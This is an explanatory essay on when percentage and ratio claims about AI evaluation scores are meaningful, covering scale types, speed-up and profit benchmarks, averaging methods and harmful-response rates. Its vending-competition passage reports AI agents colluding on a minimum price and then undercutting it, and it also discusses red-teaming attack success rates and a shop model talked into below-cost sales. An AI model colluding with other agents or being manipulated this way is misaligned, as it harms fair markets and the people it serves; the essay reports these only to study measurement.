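# What percentage and ratio claims mean on AI evaluation scales that have no natural maximum

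## When "twice as much" is true of a score

AI evaluation assigns numbers to what AI systems do, such as how many test problems a model solves, how often it goes along with a harmful request, or how long a task it can finish. People often compare these numbers by dividing one by another, then report that a new model is "twice as capable" as the old one or "40 percent safer". Some of these claims are true or false as facts about the models, but the truth of others depends on where the makers of the scale chose to put its zero. Measurement theory has a test for telling the two kinds apart. AI evaluation makes little use of the theory, as Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, although the part that matters for relative claims is sixty to eighty years old and fits on a page.

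Temperature is the textbook example of a ratio that depends on where the scale puts zero. Suppose yesterday's high was 10 degrees Celsius and today's is 20, so today looks twice as hot. In Fahrenheit, the same highs are 50 and 68, and today looks 36 percent hotter. In kelvin, whose zero is the lowest possible temperature, they are 283.15 and 293.15, and today is about 3.5 percent hotter.

Comparisons between gaps depend less on the choice of scale. In Celsius, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is half the rise from 20 to 40. The same two rises are 18 and 36 degrees in Fahrenheit, and 10 and 20 in kelvin, so the first is half the second on all three scales.

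### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual names for these differences come from Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A British scientific committee had spent seven years on whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, and had ended in disagreement. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, thought the members were really quarrelling over the word "measurement". He proposed to ask of any scale how far someone can change its numbers and still have it serve every purpose it served before. A change that passes is a permissible transformation. Three types of scale matter for AI scores:

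- An ordinal scale fixes only the order of the things scored. Any increasing function is permissible, however much it stretches one stretch of the scale and squeezes another. Mineral hardness, which geologists rank by seeing which stone scratches which, is Stevens's example.
- An interval scale leaves both zero and unit free. The permissible transformations are those of the form ax + b, with a above 0. To turn Celsius into Fahrenheit, take a = 9/5 and b = 32. Calendar dates work the same way.
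- A ratio scale has a fixed zero, and its unit alone is free. The permissible transformations are ax, with a above 0. Lengths and weights are on ratio scales, and so are periods of time: one wait can be twice as long as another, though no date is twice another date.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a claim meaningful when its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the numbers in it. In their example, a thermometer reads 100 degrees Fahrenheit one day and 110 the next, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the readings are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. Adding "in Fahrenheit" makes the claim that the ratio is 1.10 definitely true. But it is then partly a claim about Fahrenheit, as Suppes and Zinnes point out, and no experiment on the weather could show that Fahrenheit was the right choice.

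The algebra behind this is short. Let x, y, z and w be four scores.

(ax) / (ay) = x / y

(ax + b) / (ay + b) ≠ x / y, unless b = 0 or x = y

[(ax + b) − (ay + b)] / [(az + b) − (aw + b)] = a(x − y) / a(z − w) = (x − y) / (z − w)

The unit a cancels from the first and third lines, but b prevents it from cancelling in the second. The shift b cancels only when one score is subtracted from another, so the ratio of two scores depends on b, and anyone free to choose b can produce nearly any ratio. If a thermometer's zero is set at 9 degrees Celsius, the two days above read 1 and 11, which makes today eleven times as hot as yesterday. With the zero at 10, yesterday reads 0 and the ratio is undefined. With the zero at 15, the readings are −5 and 5, and the ratio is −1.

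Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2026, that the zero point of IQ is also arbitrary. Psychologists set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 by convention, so a score of 150 does not mean that someone is 50 percent cleverer than average. If they had set the average at 0, the same arithmetic would make that person infinitely cleverer than average. Many AI capability scores also have a zero set by convention, though a few designers have tried to build scales with a true zero.

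"30 percent better" means (x − y) / y = 0.3, which is the same as x / y = 1.3. The additive constant b cancels in the numerator but not in the denominator, so every claim of "percent better" or "percent safer" needs a ratio scale, just as "twice" does.

Suppes and Zinnes test whether a whole statement stays true or false when the scale changes, rather than whether each operation in it is allowed. For temperatures in Celsius, it is meaningless to say that Monday's and Tuesday's highs add up to more than Wednesday's, because changing the unit and zero point can change the answer. Saying that January's average high exceeds February's also involves adding, but it is meaningful because the same change can't affect which average is higher. On an ordinal scale, even a comparison of averages can reverse. If one system scores 1 and 5 on two tasks and another scores 2 and 3, the first leads by an average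 of 3 to 2.5. Relabeling 1, 2, 3 and 5 as 1, 4, 5 and 6 preserves their order, but the second system then leads by 4.5 to 3.5. Stevens granted that researchers who average ordinal scores often get useful results, and how strictly the rule should bind them is still disputed.

According to Suppes and Zinnes, the type of a scale depends on which relations between real things the numbers have to reproduce. It therefore can't be determined from the numbers alone. Perrier's sketch for AI starts from a set of systems and the relation "at least as capable as", which a scale then represents by "greater than or equal to" between numbers. If that relation is the only evidence, any increasing function of the scores represents it equally well, and the scale is ordinal even if scores are reported to many decimal places. Treating it as a stronger type assumes something about the systems because, as Narens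 (1981) notes, a choice of scale type carries empirical assumptions about the thing measured.

### What a maximum supplies

A score with a fixed bottom and a fixed top allows one relative statement without comparison to another system, the percentage of the maximum. An exam mark of 60 out of 100 is 60 percent of the marks available. Both ends have to be fixed. On the Celsius scale, the freezing and boiling points of water can serve as the two ends. A temperature of 20°C is 20 percent of the way from freezing to boiling, and Fahrenheit gives the same answer: (68 − 32) / (212 − 32) = 36 / 180 = 0.20. The calculation uses only differences, so the arbitrary zero doesn't affect the result.

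Many AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report the share of tasks solved, so they have a maximum. "40 percent is twice 20 percent" is correct as a statement about tasks, because a count's zero and unit are fixed rather than chosen. Suppes and Zinnes call this type of scale an absolute scale. The ratio is harder to justify as a statement about ability. Lewis notes that a model with a score of zero is seldom completely incapable, and that a perfect score seldom amounts to total mastery. The score of a system that knows nothing may also be above zero. On a multiple-choice test with five options, random guessing earns 20 percent, so a model at 40 percent has only twice the score of such a system. Measured from the guessing level, 40 percent is a quarter of the way to a perfect score and 60 percent is half.

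Many scores have no maximum. Nobody knows the largest possible speed-up, the longest task or the highest chess rating. "Percent of the maximum" is undefined for these scores, so anyone who wants to make a relative claim has to use a substitute, and four are common.

| Substitute | What one calculates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to a baseline | score / baseline's score | a ratio scale |
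| Gap fraction | (score − lower) / (upper − lower) | at least an interval scale, and two reference points |
| Odds | p / (1 − p), where p is a probability | a probability of success, or a curve that turns score differences into one |
| Conversion into another quantity | the time or computing power that another system needs to reach the same score | a reliable order, and a ratio scale for the other quantity |

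A gap fraction measures how far a score lies between two reference points, as in the freezing-to-boiling calculation, but the reference points are chosen systems or performance levels. The fraction stays the same when the scale's zero or unit changes, but it depends heavily on which two reference points are chosen. The 20°C day is 20 percent of the way from freezing to boiling and 54 percent of the way from freezing to human body temperature.

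Scores can be converted into time lags even if the original scale only ranks models. Suppose one laboratory's model reaches a certain score in January and a rival's model reaches the same score in July. Applying any increasing function to the scores leaves equal scores equal, so the lag would still be six months. Months are on a ratio scale, so one lag can be twice another even where no score is twice another. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) generally warns against arithmetic on benchmark scores but considers measuring such lags a good use of them, except when every model is so close to a test's maximum score that catching up means nothing. The lag doesn't show how much the models improved in those six months.

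### Odds and the logistic curve

Several AI scales use odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A success rate of 50 percent gives odds of 1, 90 percent gives odds of 9, and 99 percent gives 99. Probabilities stop at 1, so no model can be twice as likely to succeed as one that already succeeds 60 percent of the time. Odds have a true zero and no maximum, so they can always be doubled. Doubling odds of 9 gives 18, which is a success rate of about 94.7 percent.

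The logistic curve connects odds to scales without a top. It is an S-shaped curve that takes a difference d between two positions on an unbounded scale, such as a model's ability minus a test's difficulty, and returns a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here e is the constant 2.718. If ability and difficulty are equal, d is 0 and p is 50 percent. When ability is one unit above difficulty, p is 73 percent; two units above gives 88 percent, and one unit below gives 27 percent. The odds, p / (1 − p), equal e^d, so each extra unit multiplies them by 2.718 anywhere on the scale. Shifting the whole scale by a constant leaves d unchanged, so the choice of zero doesn't affect p. Stretching the scale changes d, so the formula has to be rescaled to give the same probabilities.

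In Lewis's illustration, model A is two units above a test's difficulty and model B is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. A scores 88 percent and B scores 27 percent. A succeeds 3.3 times as often as B and fails about one-sixth as often, since their failure rates are 12 and 73 percent. A's odds of success are 7.4 and B's are 0.37, so A's odds are about 20 times as high, or e³. These figures are consistent because an odds ratio always equals the ratio of the success rates multiplied by the inverse ratio of the failure rates, and 3.3 times 6.1 is about 20. If a press release uses one of these figures to say how many times "better" A is, readers can't determine whether the figure is correct without knowing whether it compares success rates, failure rates or odds.

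The sizes of the gaps also depend on the choice of curve. Another S-shaped curve could fit the same success rates about as well but put A and B a different distance apart. The logistic curve gives exact odds for this test, but the claim that A is three units more able depends on choosing that curve.

### From a score to what people care about

Even a score on a perfect ratio scale can fail to support "twice as capable", and Lewis's essay is mostly about why. A reader who judges ability from a score makes two inferences. The first is from the score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions of a certain kind. The second is from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at maths.

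Both steps usually preserve order. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4, the higher scorer is probably the better mathematician, even if the test is short and rather narrow. The steps do not preserve ratios. It does not follow that the higher scorer is 50 percent better at maths, or that the gap in ability between the two pupils is twice the gap between the lower scorer and a classmate who scored 3. Lewis argues that such conclusions would require a nearly lawlike relationship between the score and the measured skill, and that the measured skill would have to be almost identical to mathematical ability.

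Doubling a score doubles usefulness only if usefulness is a fixed multiple of the score. Suppose usefulness always rises with the score, and a model's score goes from 20 to 40. If usefulness grows with the square of the score, the model becomes four times as useful. If it grows with the square root, the model becomes 1.4 times as useful. The model is more useful in both cases, but not twice as useful. Both relationships are plausible for real work. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is worthless until it is right nearly all the time, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, where even a tiny success rate would change the world.

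Lewis perhaps overstates a little how easily order survives. The essay says it survives as long as the correlation at each step is above zero, but two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. If scores correlate at 0.6 with the measured skill, and that skill correlates at 0.6 with what people care about, the correlation between scores and what people care about can in principle be as low as −0.28. It is 0.36 if whatever distorts the score is unrelated to whatever distorts the other link. That is a fair assumption for a pupil who sits an exam once, but a weaker one for a model whose developers have trained it towards the exam. The conclusion that order is far sturdier than ratio still holds.

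A ratio between scores sometimes also holds for the ability people care about. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a sprint time is very nearly what people mean by speed. Running speed is on a ratio scale and also helps a footballer, but no one can say how much better a player gets by running 10 percent faster, and great players do not run ten times faster than ordinary ones.

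Lewis takes seriously, but does not accept, the objection that there may be no "true" capability for scores to distort, only tests and scores. People cannot define a happy childhood exactly, but they know that it is not proportional to the money spent on birthday presents. They can even rank some differences in qualities they cannot measure exactly. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Such comparisons provide more information than a ranking but much less than an interval scale, and the same seems roughly true of "capability".

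Temperature measurement once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol do not expand in quite the same way, so the size of a degree varied between early thermometers. Physicists spent a long time going back and forth between theory and instruments before they settled on a scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. Lewis doubts that AI researchers can soon repeat this. The differences between thermometers were small, whereas measures of AI progress produce curves of different shapes, and AI has few fixed points like freezing and boiling to check them against.

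### Natural units and mixed bags of tasks

Some scores support conclusions about the thing being measured much better than others do. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, drew a useful distinction in a post on 6 February 2026, which she describes as unvetted and outside her own field. Some metrics estimate a quantity that exists apart from the test, such as an AI agent's profits, the time that AI help saves a worker, the length of task that a model can complete, or the amount of text that it can take in at once. These have natural units such as dollars, hours and words. Chess-style ratings belong to a related group of "toy" metrics, which have clear units because the units are part of the activity itself, but which are less informative about anything outside it.

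A typical benchmark is a set of varied tasks with a rule for combining the results into a score, usually the fraction solved. By choosing the tasks and their weights, its designers determine how much the score rises for an improvement at each level of ability. If many tasks are close to one level of difficulty, a small improvement at that level will raise the score a lot.

Her example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that had 300 problems in its main tiers in December 2025. A model that solves half of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. A jump of 20 points means 60 more problems solved, which could come from a broad gain in mathematical ability or from a single new trick that works on 60 similar problems. Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. She describes one model that solves about 40 percent of the main problems and 20 percent of an extra-hard tier,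 and another that solves 60 percent and 5 percent. Which of them is better at mathematics depends on how much the hard tier should count, and the benchmark doesn't determine that.

She thinks pooling many benchmarks may not help much. Their designers work under the same pressures and tend to make the same choices, so twenty benchmarks that agree might provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. She has more hope for a set of tasks chosen according to a principle, such as GDPval, which she understands as an attempt at a representative sample of knowledge work. GDPval scores models by blind comparison with human workers.

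Natural units fix only one of Lewis's two links. Reaction time is on a ratio scale, and a person who responds in half the time is twice as fast without being twice as clever. Vocabulary is a count of words, yet going from 2,000 words of a language to 3,000 is a far bigger advance than going from 30,000 to 31,000. Similarly, an agent that earns 200 dollars where another earns 100 has earned twice as much in any currency, but calling it twice as good at business requires evidence beyond the earnings.

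## Speed-ups and profits

Published scores for speed and profit are seldom raw seconds or dollars, which should be the easiest scores to compare because both are on ratio scales, even though neither has a maximum. A speed-up is one running time divided by another, and a profit is a balance minus the money an agent started with. The test's designer chooses the baseline time and the starting sum, and those choices can change a relative claim as much as an arbitrary zero does.

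### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

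speed-up = running time of the starting code / running time of the finished code

Suppose the starting code takes 52 minutes. Mythos Preview's version then takes 1 minute, the researcher's takes 13, and Opus 4's takes a little over 17. If Anthropic had instead started from code that takes 104 minutes, and the three final programs were the same, the speed-ups would double to 104x, 8x and 6x, even though none of the programs had improved.

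Anthropic warns about this in a footnote. The size of the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and 52x is not a speed-up of real-world training. The footnote recommends comparing the models with one another and with the researcher. If T is the running time of the starting code, and a and b are the running times of two finished programs, T cancels from that comparison:

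(T / a) / (T / b) = b / a

So Mythos Preview's program runs about 13 times as fast as the researcher's and about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's, whichever starting code is used.

This assumes that the models would write the same programs whatever code they started from, which they may not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on two versions of the task. On the original version, Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were nearly tied, at 69.61x and 68.54x. On the harder version, which starts from code that is already well optimised, Mythos 5 reached 8.36x and Opus 5 reached 14.19x, a lead of 70 percent. Anthropic also changed the prompt, so the starting code may not explain the whole difference, but it is unsafe to assume that a ratio between two models measured from one starting point will hold from another.

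Code that people have tuned for a long time leaves even less room for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a community project to speed up the training of a small language model. Its human contributors now make gains of about 1 percent, each at an estimated cost of $2,500. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had six models work on it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the code by 1 to 1.5 percent, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI. Neither model is Mythos Preview, so this is not a controlled comparison with 52x, but Anthropic's footnote would lead one to expect this sort of contrast.

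Speed-ups are also a poor guide to effort. In another of Anthropic's tasks, the model has to speed up a kernel (a low-level routine that does heavy computation). The system card treats a 4x speed-up as equivalent to one hour of human work, 200x to eight hours and 300x to forty. A kernel with a 300x speed-up is therefore 1.5 times as fast as one with a 200x speed-up, but takes a person five times as long to produce. Opus 5's best result, 449x, is about 1.5 times the forty-hour mark, but that doesn't mean the model did the equivalent of sixty hours of human work.

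### "Percent faster" and "percent less time"

A job that takes 60 minutes takes 40 if someone does it 50 percent faster, because the rate goes up by half and the time falls by a third. If it takes 50 percent less time, it takes 30 minutes, and the rate has doubled. That is 100 percent faster. The two ways of speaking convert into each other:

share of time saved = 1 − 1 / speed-up

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of time saved)

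The results on Anthropic's training-code task look very different in the two forms.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Researcher, 4 to 8 hours | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 3x | 4x | 52x |
| Percent faster | 200% | 300% | 5,100% |
| Percent less time | 67% | 75% | 98% |

Mythos Preview's speed-up is 13 times the researcher's, but it saves only 1.3 times as much running time. Both figures are correct. Time saved cannot exceed 100 percent, so it rises little once a program is already fast. Doubling the speed-up from 52x to 104x would save only one more percentage point. The doubling would matter little to someone who runs the program once and waits for the result, but it would matter to a laboratory that keeps its computers busy all year, because code that is twice as fast trains twice as many small models on the same machines.

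Studies of AI help at work report changes in either time or speed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a survey of such claims, cites developers who finished a programming task in 56 percent less time with the coding assistant Copilot, which makes them 127 percent faster. It also cites experienced open-source developers who took 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025, which makes them 16 percent slower. Consultants in a third study were "25% faster". Without the underlying times, a reader can't tell whether they took 20 percent less time or 25 percent less.

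A speed-up also depends on which steps are timed. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of knowledge work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper puts GPT-5's speed-up at 1.12x to 1.39x when an expert reviews the output and redoes whatever fails. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6x in that workflow, even if every output were perfect.

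Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

If a step takes a fifth of a job's time, speeding up that step 52x makes the whole job only 1.24 times as fast. An infinite speed-up would make it 1.25 times as fast. Anthropic's figures similarly shrink as they cover more of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median respondent in a March poll of 130 research staff estimated about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In July, Anthropic judged that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its AI progress.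 These figures measure different things over different periods, so they are not interchangeable measures of the speed-up from AI.

### Profits and balances

Some benchmarks score an agent by the money it makes. In Vending-Bench 2, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

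That estimate can serve as a baseline or as the upper of two reference points, but it isn't a maximum, because a cleverer strategy might earn more. A model that ended the year with $12,600 would have 20 percent of what Andon Labs expects from a good human strategy.

A baseline like this is only useful for comparing runs under the same rules. In a test that Andon Labs released in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines on a San Francisco street and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is 18 percent of $63,000, but the percentage would mean little because each agent's revenue depended on what its rivals charged.

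Even under the same rules, the ratio between two agents' results depends on whether it compares balances or profits. If both start with $500, and one ends with $1,000 and the other with $2,000, the second has twice the balance but three times the profit ($1,500 against $500). Converting to another currency changes neither ratio. The two ratios differ because profit is measured from the starting money and the balance from zero.

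The profit ratio better describes what the agents achieved. If the designers had given each agent $5,000 and the profits had stayed the same, the balances would be $5,500 and $6,500. The second agent would then have only 18 percent more money, but still three times the profit. The balances are more useful for comparing what each agent has left to spend.

But profit ratios stop being meaningful when an agent earns little or nothing. The table compares the agent that ended with $2,000 to four possible rivals.

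| Rival ends with | Rival's profit | Ratio of balances | Ratio of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | 2 | 3 |
| $501 | $1 | 4 | 1,500 |
| $500 | $0 | 4 | undefined |
| $400 | −$100 | 5 | −15 |

The rivals in the second and third rows are one dollar apart, so "1,500 times the profit" mostly reflects how close the rival came to breaking even. The −15 in the last row has no sensible meaning. If both agents lose money, the worse one gets the higher ratio, since a loss of $300 divided by a loss of $100 is 3. Percentage changes have the same problem. An agent that goes from losing $100 to earning $200 has improved by $300, but the usual formula gives −300 percent.

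Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop lost money over time, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Because the shop made a loss, it makes no sense to say that a later model earned "twice the profit". The difference in dollars between two results is always defined, and it doesn't depend on the starting money.

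### Averaging the ratios

Most benchmarks contain more than one task, so evaluators have to combine the speed-ups. Suppose system A takes 60 minutes on one task and 20 on another, while system B takes 120 and 10. A's speed-ups relative to B are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, but B's speed-ups relative to A are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each system appears to be 25 percent faster than the other.

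Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, leads to mistaken conclusions when the results are ratios to a baseline. They recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root. Here it gives √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so neither system is ahead. It gives consistent answers because the baseline's times separate from the rest:

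√(x₁/y₁ × x₂/y₂) = √(x₁ × x₂) / √(y₁ × y₂)

Swapping the two systems changes the geometric mean of their ratios to its reciprocal, which is useful when neither system is a natural baseline. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), which compares the running times of different correct fixes for the same software fault, uses the geometric mean for that reason.

But A needs 80 minutes for both tasks and B needs 130. Anyone who has to do both will finish 1.6 times as fast with A, and neither 1.25 nor 1 reflects that. Smith (1988) raised this objection in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*. He held that the ultimate measure of a computer's performance is the time it takes to do a given amount of work, and he called the geometric mean "consistently wrong". He supported this with data from Fleming and Wallace's own article, in which program 1 makes up 60 percent of the workload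 and program 2 the rest.

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the slowest by average time but the fastest by geometric mean. Smith advised adding up the times before dividing by a baseline. For speeds, he recommended the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. It agrees with total time when the weights match the work done.

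Total time has a weakness too, because it gives the longest programs the most weight. That suits someone who runs those programs in those proportions, but in a benchmark the length of a program is often arbitrary. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, gives the example of two programs from a standard processor test that take 503 and 113 seconds on a certain machine, though nobody thinks the first is four and a half times as important. He recommends the geometric mean where equal percentage changes should count equally, and the harmonic mean of speeds where total time matters. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects all the simple means, because a gain on a three-day program should not count the same as a gain on a three-second one, and leaves the weights to the benchmark's makers or users. The dispute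 seems to be about how much each task matters, which is a judgement that every average involves and that no formula can settle.

The choice between average time saved and geometric mean speed-up has already changed the order of two leading AI systems. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to speed up 32 scientific programs. They shrank the original workloads to fit on one machine, so the running times are a poor guide to a task's importance, and they gave every task equal weight. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved more of the running time on average, 67.4 percent to Claude Opus 5.5's 59.4 percent, but Opus 5.5 had the higher geometric mean speed-up, 3.94x to 3.83x.

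Averaging the shares of time saved is equivalent to assuming that all 32 starting programs take equally long and comparing the total times before and after. By this measure, the overall speed-ups are 3.1x for Sonnet 5.5 and 2.5x for Opus 5.5. A very large speed-up on one task adds little to this measure but can raise a geometric mean substantially. The Opus 5.5 figure includes three runs that safety classifiers stopped, which Liu and colleagues counted as failures that saved no time. On the other 29 tasks, Opus 5.5 saved an average of 65.6 percent of the time.

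The choice of average can even change whether a tool appears to help. Lijo constructs a case in which AI slows down the typical task but saves time on long ones. Tasks take 20.9 percent longer with AI by the arithmetic mean of the time ratios and 10.5 percent longer by the geometric mean, but total hours fall by 10.4 percent. A manager who pays for the hours should buy the tool, although most tasks will take longer with it.

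The geometric mean also fails when any score is zero, because the result is then zero however good the other scores are. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a test of code for high-performance computing, assigns incorrect programs a speed-up of zero, so a geometric mean of its scores would be zero for any system with at least one failure. Liu and colleagues avoid this by scoring a failure as 1x, as if the agent had left the program unchanged. That is reasonable if the user can tell that the new program is wrong and go back to the old one, but too generous if the error goes unnoticed.

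The geometric mean doesn't work for amounts that can be negative. A profit of $400 and a loss of $100 multiply to a negative number, which has no real square root. A loss of $400 and a loss of $100 multiply to a positive number, and its square root gives a "typical" profit of $200 even though both amounts were losses. Profits and losses in dollars therefore require the ordinary average, which for these two losses is a loss of $250.

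## Harmful-response rates and crash rates

A chatbot that responds harmfully to 2 of every 100 test prompts has a harmful-response rate of 2 percent. Like the share of tasks solved, this rate comes from counts, so 2 percent is twice 1 percent. "50 percent safer" should therefore be easier to check than most relative claims. However, testers count harmful responses and road authorities count crashes, rather than safety itself, so the percentage depends on which event they count and how many chances it had to happen.

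### From 2 percent to 1 percent

If an old model responds harmfully to 2 percent of a set of prompts and a new model to 1 percent, there are at least four correct ways to compare them.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1% / 2% | 0.5, or 50% fewer harmful responses |
| Risk difference | 2% − 1% | 1 percentage point |
| Ratio of safe responses | 99% / 98% | 1.01, or about 1% more safe responses |
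| Odds ratio | (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.02 / 0.98) | 0.495, or 50.5% lower odds of harm |

A user who will send the same prompts either way can use the relative risk to see what share of the harm remains. A developer can use the risk difference to see how much harm the change prevents, which here is 10,000 harmful responses per million prompts. A fall from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent has the same relative risk but prevents only 100 per million, so a costly fix might be worth making in the first case but not the second. A customer who wants to know how much more often the model will behave acceptably can use the ratio of safe responses, which here is barely above 1.

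The odds ratio is useful to analysts because it shows the same size of change whether they count harmful or safe responses. If the harmful-response rate falls from 2 to 1 percent, the odds of a harmful response are multiplied by 0.495, and the odds of a safe one by the reciprocal, 2.02. The relative risk depends on which they count, since harmful responses halve while safe ones rise by 1 percent. The odds ratio is close to the relative risk for rare events, but not for common ones. If the harmful-response rate falls from 60 to 30 percent, the relative risk is still 0.5, but the odds ratio is 0.29, which does not mean there are 71 percent fewer harmful responses.

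The word "safer" fits all four rows of the table. A reader who has both rates can work out any of the four, whereas "50 percent safer" alone doesn't show whether the old rate was 2 percent or 60 percent.

All four comparisons also treat every harmful response as equally bad. Some tests have judges score severity, but a plain count omits both severity and whether the model knew anything dangerous enough to pass on. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge and compliance separately in four models from 2024. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of questions correctly on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Since their test scores were similar, o1's lower compliance rate is good evidence of lower risk. Gemini 1.5 Pro also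 complied with fewer than 15 percent, but it scored only 45 percent on the chemistry test, so its compliance would probably have given an attacker less help than o1's.

### More attempts, smaller percentages

People usually send a chatbot more than one request. If each attempt has the same probability p of producing a harmful response, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in n attempts is

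1 − (1 − p)^n

This formula turns the same two models into very different safety claims.

| Attempts | Old model (2% per attempt) | New model (1% per attempt) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 48% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | 27% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The top row is relevant to someone with a single question, and the lower rows to anyone worried about an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can keep asking. The new model mostly delays that attacker. The first harmful response takes 100 attempts on average instead of 50, so the improvement is still twofold when measured in attempts.

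The formula assumes that every attempt carries the same risk, but real prompts differ in risk. A model that always responds harmfully to 2 particular requests out of 100, and never to the other 98, has a single-try rate of 2 percent. Repeating every request fifty times will still draw harmful responses from only those 2. If a second model has a 2 percent chance of responding harmfully on any try at any request, its single-try rate is the same, but after fifty tries each, about 64 of the 100 requests will have produced at least one harmful response.

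Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran Llama 2, an older open model, under 49 settings. With one try per request, it gave harmful responses to about 20 percent of requests under nearly all of them. With 49 tries per request, the share of requests that got at least one harmful response differed widely between settings, because the average risk had barely changed but was spread differently over the requests.

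*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also points out that accident risks, such as bad health advice, are likely to grow with the number of users. If the new model has half the old one's harmful-response rate but receives three times as many prompts, it will produce 1.5 times as many harmful responses. The paper raises this because at least six AI companies have safety frameworks that refer, openly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allow weaker safeguards if a rival has already released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. A company could then correctly describe its model as no riskier than the rival's while adding to the total harm.

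### When a test finds no harmful responses

Suppose the old model gives 6 harmful responses to 300 prompts and the new one gives none. The relative risk is 0 / 6 = 0, so someone might claim that the new model is 100 percent safer. If a third model gives one harmful response, its risk relative to the second is undefined, because the calculation divides by zero. Odds ratios have the same problem. The risk difference is still defined, and is 2 percentage points between the first two models.

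A model can give no harmful responses to 300 prompts even if its true rate of harmful responses is above zero. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 5 percent when p is 0.994 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, the test therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1 in 100. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit on the rate as about 3 / n after n trials with no events. If the predecessor's rate was about 2 percent, the "100 percent safer" model may still produce harmful responses half as often.

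Ratios based on small counts above zero are nearly as unreliable. If the rates of 2 and 1 percent come from 6 and 3 harmful responses to 300 prompts each, the usual 95 percent interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.13 to 2.0, so the new model's rate of harmful responses could be anywhere from an eighth of the old model's to twice as high. With 600 and 300 harmful responses to 30,000 prompts each, the interval narrows to between 0.44 and 0.57.

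### Comparing attack success rates

Many harm rates come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers then report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that this is usually the share of goals the testers reach, not the share of attempts that work, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. A judge, either a person or a program, decides what counts as success.

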